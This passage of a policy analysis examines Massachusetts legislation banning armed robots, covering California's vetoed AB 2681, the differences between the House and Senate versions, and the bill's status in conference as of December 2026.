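The Senate's summary of its amendment, which Will Brownsberger published, says that police could use armed robots to destroy bombs "with a proper warrant". This suggests that police would need a warrant for every use, which would be a strange requirement for a bomb squad called to a suspicious package. Under the House bill, the squad would need a warrant only where officers would need one to go in themselves. The Senate's summary does not mention unarmed robots or reports.

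### California's AB 2681

The main case against limiting police comes from California. In February 2024, Assemblywoman Akilah Weber introduced AB 2681, which Boston Dynamics sponsored. The original bill closely copied the 2023 Massachusetts weapons ban, with the same fines and short list of police uses, but it had no rules on warrants or reports. Legislators later reduced the fine to between $100 and $2,000.

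The bill passed both chambers with no votes against it, but police groups objected in the final weeks. On 20 August, the state senate amended the bill to exempt all government bodies, then removed the exemption three days later. The California Police Chiefs Association said in a statement in the CalMatters record that it would now "adamantly oppose" the bill. Weber felt "blindsided" by the late opposition, according to DroneXL's *California governor vetoes ban on armed police drones* (2024).

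Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 22 September. In *AB 2681 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) supported the aim of banning armed robots but objected that the bill would also stop police from using them in helpful ways. His example was an armed suspect barricaded in a building. Police sometimes send in a robot with "less-lethal force", meaning weapons such as tear gas that are not supposed to kill, to drive the suspect out. The police chiefs gave the same example and added that without a robot, officers would have to expose themselves to gunfire.

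The objection from Newsom and the chiefs is harder to dismiss because they did not defend using robots to kill people. It also applies to Massachusetts, because every version of the bill there counts chemical agents and rubber bullets as weapons, and the House bill has no exception for police who use them against a barricaded gunman.

The bill's supporters mainly answered a different argument. ACLU California Action (2024) said Newsom had put "the whims of the police lobby" ahead of residents' safety and privacy, and called the banned machines "killer police robots". That description is fair for the Dallas robot but not for one that delivers tear gas.

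A stronger argument against exempting police is that they tend to use new powers more widely than first intended. The California Senate Committee on Public Safety cited an expert who made this point about technology that police obtain for the most horrific situations. A drone approved this year to gas a barricaded gunman might be flown over a demonstration a few years later. The risk is real, but it justifies a tight exception better than a complete ban. Massachusetts could let police use a robot to deliver tear gas to an armed person barricaded in a building, require a report each time, and still forbid killing by robot and any use on crowds.

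California police already need approval from their city council or county board before they acquire or use armed robots, and the public can comment first. In late 2022, San Francisco's supervisors approved a policy allowing police robots to kill, then reversed the decision within days after a public outcry. Some local control therefore remains in California even if the governor vetoes a ban. The Massachusetts drafts would not give town officials a similar vote.

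Weber, by then State Senator Akilah Weber Pierson, tried again in 2025 with a bill that exempted government employees acting within the scope of their jobs. It also stated that it did not "sanction, authorize, prohibit, or regulate" robots that government bodies buy or operate, according to the California Legislature's *Weapons* (2025). This time the opposition came from the ACLU and other critics, who called the exemption a loophole, according to the Daily Journal's *'Killer robots' bill debate turns tense over exception for police*. The bill cleared a committee 6–0 but died in February 2026.

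The two California bills also show how a police exemption could split the Massachusetts coalition. A full exemption would matter little to Boston Dynamics, which objects mainly to private buyers who arm robots, but it would remove much of the ACLU's reason for wanting a law.

### Objections in Massachusetts

Representative John Gaskey of Carver, a Republican, cast the only vote against the House bill. He told the Greenfield Recorder's roll call column that the bill was a "feel-good" measure that would stifle innovation and make it illegal for farmers to spray crops by drone. He is probably wrong about the farmers, because a crop sprayer is not designed to hurt people, but the House bill has no exception for agriculture that would make this certain. Gaskey also said the bill gives government more power to infringe on privacy. It gives police no new search powers, but since it was changed in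 May 2026, it does little to protect privacy either.

Police could make the same case in Massachusetts as in California. Thor Eells of the National Tactical Officers Association argued in 2019 that existing law was enough. Gun owners could object that a firearms license would be no defense under the House bill. Someone who can legally carry a pistol in public would commit a crime by mounting it on a robot, even at home and for self-defense. The bill's backers would presumably answer that a license is a judgment about the person holding the gun, and no one holds a gun mounted on a robot.

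## The bill's progress from 2023 to December 2026

Few Massachusetts legislators have opposed the ban on armed robots, but it lapsed at the end of the 2023–2024 session and will lapse again unless it reaches the governor by 5 January 2027. Public sources can make the ban look further along than it is. PRIA's *An Act relative to economic development in the commonwealth* (2026), a page on a bill-tracking site, labels the economic development bill "Passed", but the House and Senate have passed different versions and neither is law.

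### The 2023–2024 session

Massachusetts legislators file thousands of bills each session, and most do not pass. Sabadosa and Moore filed two copies of their bill in September 2023, about eight months after the session's deadline for new bills, so both chambers had to agree to admit the copies. The Judiciary Committee received Sabadosa's in late September. The House did not agree to send Moore's there until 19 October, according to the Massachusetts Legislature.

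The Judiciary Committee, which has members from both chambers, held its hearing on 21 November 2023. Boston Dynamics and two industry groups testified in favor. After a hearing, the committee votes on whether to report the bill, which means sending it on with a recommendation, and it may rewrite the text first. The committee extended its deadline twice, to 30 April and then to 30 June 2024. The 2024 redraft appears in the record on 10 July, three weeks before formal sessions normally end in an election year, but it did not become law.

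The Senate tried a quicker route on 11 July, the day after the redraft appeared, by adopting an amendment called "Responsible Robotics" to its economic development bill. Governor Maura Healey had proposed that bill, a package of state borrowing and policy changes, in March. A floor amendment needs no hearing or committee report of its own, but it changes only one chamber's version of a bill, and the House had already passed a different version.

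When the chambers pass different versions, they can appoint a conference committee of three representatives and three senators to negotiate a single text, which each chamber then votes on as a whole. A conference committee was working on the 2024 package by 26 July, according to *Mass Leads Act* (2024), a bulletin from the Massachusetts Taxpayers Foundation, a budget research group. The bulletin put the proposed borrowing at up to $3.96 billion and described major policy differences between the chambers, including on juvenile justice.

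Both chambers approved the compromise on 14 November 2024, and Healey signed it in part six days later, according to Plural Policy's *An Act relative to strengthening Massachusetts' economic leadership* (2024). The compromise no longer included the robot ban, which negotiators had removed, according to Hoodline's *Beacon Hill moves to pull the plug on armed robots* (2026), which cited Moore's office. Hoodline is a local news site and not a strong source on its own. However, the sponsors filed the whole ban again early in 2025, which supports Hoodline's account because refiling would have made little sense if most of the ban were already law.

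Hoodline gave no reason for the removal, and the negotiators do not appear to have given one publicly. The planning agency MAPC lists two other policies that were in the Senate's 2024 version but not in the final act, one to raise the age limit for juvenile court and one to let towns allow discounted drinks at happy hour. The negotiators may therefore have been removing the Senate's additions in general, with no particular objection to the robot ban. Two examples are not much evidence, though, and each of those policies had its own opponents.

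### From refiling to the House vote

In 2025 the sponsors filed the bill near the start of the session, and Representative Patricia Duffy joined Sabadosa's petition. Supporters also tried to add the measure to the state budget that year but withdrew the amendment. The Judiciary Committee heard the bill on 15 July 2025, and Boston Dynamics again supported it.

After the hearing, on 23 October, the committee replaced Sabadosa's copy with a new draft, House No. 4637, according to Plural Policy. Moore's copy kept its original title and had reached the Senate Ways and Means Committee by late December. Each chamber has a Ways and Means Committee, which reviews what bills would cost and in practice strongly influences which ones come to a vote.

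The House Ways and Means Committee held the October draft for almost seven months. On 19 May 2026 it reported a substitute, the 2026 House bill, which narrowed the rules on police warrants and reports so that they covered only robots carrying a weapon or disrupter. Hoodline reported that backers wanted clear rules in place before several large public gatherings in Massachusetts that summer.

The House suspended its rules and passed the bill on 20 May by 155 votes to 1, with only John Gaskey voting against. Representatives had about a day to read the new text, which may be why public descriptions of the bill continued to include the broader police rules from October. LegiScan's *Relative to civil rights and technology* (2026) lists 155 votes for the bill in its copy of the official history, the figure used here, but 154 in its own tally.

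In legislative records, this vote appears as "passed to be engrossed", which means that one chamber has approved a text and is sending it to the other. Both chambers must approve identical wording and then take a final vote to enact the bill, which still needs the governor's signature after that.

The Senate received the House bill on 21 May and referred it to its own Ways and Means Committee, which already had Moore's copy. As the end of July approached, Mintz noted that the Senate could pass the House bill separately or add the proposal to the economic development bill. The Senate did the latter, as it had in 2024.

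### The Senate amendment

Healey had filed a new economic development bill, and the House had passed its version. The Senate Ways and Means Committee sent a rewritten version to the floor on 16 July by a vote of 16 to 0. Moore then offered his robot ban as Amendment 118, and the Senate adopted the amendment on 23 July.

PRIA's list of actions gives roll call numbers for contested amendments but none for Moore's, so the Senate seems to have adopted it without recording how each senator voted. Without a count like the House's 155 to 1, it is harder to tell how strongly senators support the ban, since an amendment can pass this way because everyone likes it or because nobody thinks it worth opposing.

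The Senate approved the whole package shortly after midnight on 24 July, the Daily Hampshire Gazette reported, though the Senate's press release is dated 23 July. The package would authorize about $575 million in borrowing. It also includes safety rules for large AI developers, a ban on cryptocurrency kiosks and a disputed change to a voter-approved tax rebate law.

Both chambers had now approved a ban on armed robots in the same session, but neither had voted on the other's version.

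### How the House and Senate versions differ

The two versions have the same three prohibitions, similar exemptions for military work and the same maximum prison terms for armed robots. They differ mainly in minimum sentences, lawsuits and the treatment of police.

The Senate amendment has neither the House bill's 18-month minimum sentence nor its right to sue. Without private lawsuits, enforcement would depend almost entirely on police and prosecutors. That is a weakness when the violator is a police department, because prosecutors work with the police every day and may be reluctant to charge them.

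The Senate amendment is clearer than the House bill about disrupters, devices that fire a projectile or a jet of water at a bomb. The amendment does not count them as weapons, so a company could build a bomb squad robot with a disrupter without breaking the ban. Under the House bill, a prosecutor could argue that some disrupters are weapons when the manufacturer has them.

The Massachusetts Legislature's text of the House bill has rules on warrants and quarterly police reports. The Senate summary published by Will Brownsberger mentions a warrant but not reports. The one-paragraph summary also leaves out other police uses that the amendment permits, so the omission of reports is weak evidence that the Senate rejected them.

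These differences all look possible to settle. The negotiators could, for example, take the Senate's sentences and its definition of disrupters, and add the House's reports and right to sue. They would find it harder to compromise on minimum sentences, because a judge either can or cannot give a lighter sentence in an unusual case.

### The position in December 2026

The economic development bill went to a conference committee in the summer. Its House members are Aaron Michlewitz, Carole Fiola and Michael Soter, and its senators are Barry Finegold, Michael Rodrigues and Peter Durant. None of them sponsored the robot bill, but Michlewitz leads the committee that wrote the final House text, and Rodrigues chairs the Senate committee that has had the House bill since May.

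Finegold also chaired the Senate side of the 2024 conference committee, which dropped the ban. Senate President Karen Spilka's press release *Sweeping Economic Development Bill Passes Massachusetts Legislature* quotes the House speaker thanking Michlewitz for guiding that year's bill through as well. The leading negotiators have therefore probably dealt with the ban before.

The House's economic development bill does not appear to include a robot ban. If it doesn't, the committee can accept the Senate's section, revise it or leave it out. Leaving it out would not require a separate public vote, because legislators vote on the compromise as a whole.

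After 31 July of an election year, the Massachusetts chambers have traditionally met only in informal sessions, which have no roll calls and in which one member's objection can stop a bill. *July 31 isn't the hard deadline anymore* (Healy, 2026) reports that new rules let the chambers call formal sessions after that date for bills that have been in conference. The economic development bill needs a formal session because it would authorize borrowing, which under the state constitution requires a recorded two-thirds vote in each chamber.

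The House bill is not in conference, so it does not benefit from the new rules in the same way. The Senate could still pass it in an informal session, but a single senator could block it. If it returned to the House for a final vote, Gaskey could block it there.

The Massachusetts House clerk's *Matters Pending Before Committees of Conference* listed the economic development bill among 12 matters in late August. The bill appears to be still in conference, as there were no reports of a compromise or a signature by 5 December. Katzen (2026) reported in *Beacon Hill Roll Call* that the chambers held no roll calls from 16 to 20 November, and the Daily Hampshire Gazette's *Beacon Hill Roll Call, Nov. 23-27* (2026) reported none the following week, so they could not have given the bill final approval in either week.

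Many other bills are waiting too. Lisinski (2026) writes in *Election season is done. Holiday season is approaching* that having so much unfinished business this late in a session is new for the legislature. On 17 November, Lisinski (2026) reported in *Lower your expectations* that 13 bills were outstanding and that Michael Moran, the House majority leader, did not expect the legislature to finish them all by January.

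If the committee reaches a deal that includes the ban, both chambers must approve it and send it to Healey, who would have ten days to act. MAPC notes that she can veto individual sections because the bill authorizes spending, so she could reject the robot ban, as Governor Newsom did in California, and still sign the rest. The legislature could normally override her with a two-thirds vote in each chamber, but not after the session ends, so she would in effect have the final word on a deal reached in the last days before 5 January.

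If there is no deal by then, both the Senate amendment and the House bill will lapse. The sponsors could file the ban again for the 2027–2028 session, but the House would have to vote again, regardless of the 2026 result.

### Why wide support has not produced a law

The legislative record partly explains why the bill has not passed. The bill arrived late in its first session, and the Judiciary Committee did not report it until July 2024. Negotiators then removed the Senate's version from the 2024 package. In the second session, the House did not vote until ten weeks before the end of July, and the Senate put its version into a package that the chambers have not yet agreed on.

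The rest is inference. The most likely reason is that many legislators like the ban but few treat it as urgent. The House vote shows how many members would support the bill when it came up for a vote, but not how many would give up something else to get it passed. Leaders decide which bills reach the floor, and they have had to deal with energy, health care and the state's finances.

Including the robot ban in the economic development bill has advantages, since the governor proposed that bill and both chambers want some version of it. But the ban could fail if the chambers cannot agree on an unrelated issue, such as tax rebates, even if all six negotiators support the ban.

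Police may also have opposed the bill quietly. In California, police groups objected only in the final weeks. There is no public evidence that Massachusetts police did the same, although the House Ways and Means Committee narrowed the police rules the day before the vote. Its report gives no reason for the new text. The committee may have been responding to police, or it may have thought that a report on every drone flight was too much paperwork.

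The Senate could also have avoided a conference over the ban by passing the House bill unchanged between 21 May and 31 July. The ban would then have needed only final votes and Healey's signature. Senators may not have had time for a separate bill, but they also adopted a version without the House bill's minimum sentences or right to sue, which suggests that at least some of them wanted a different law.
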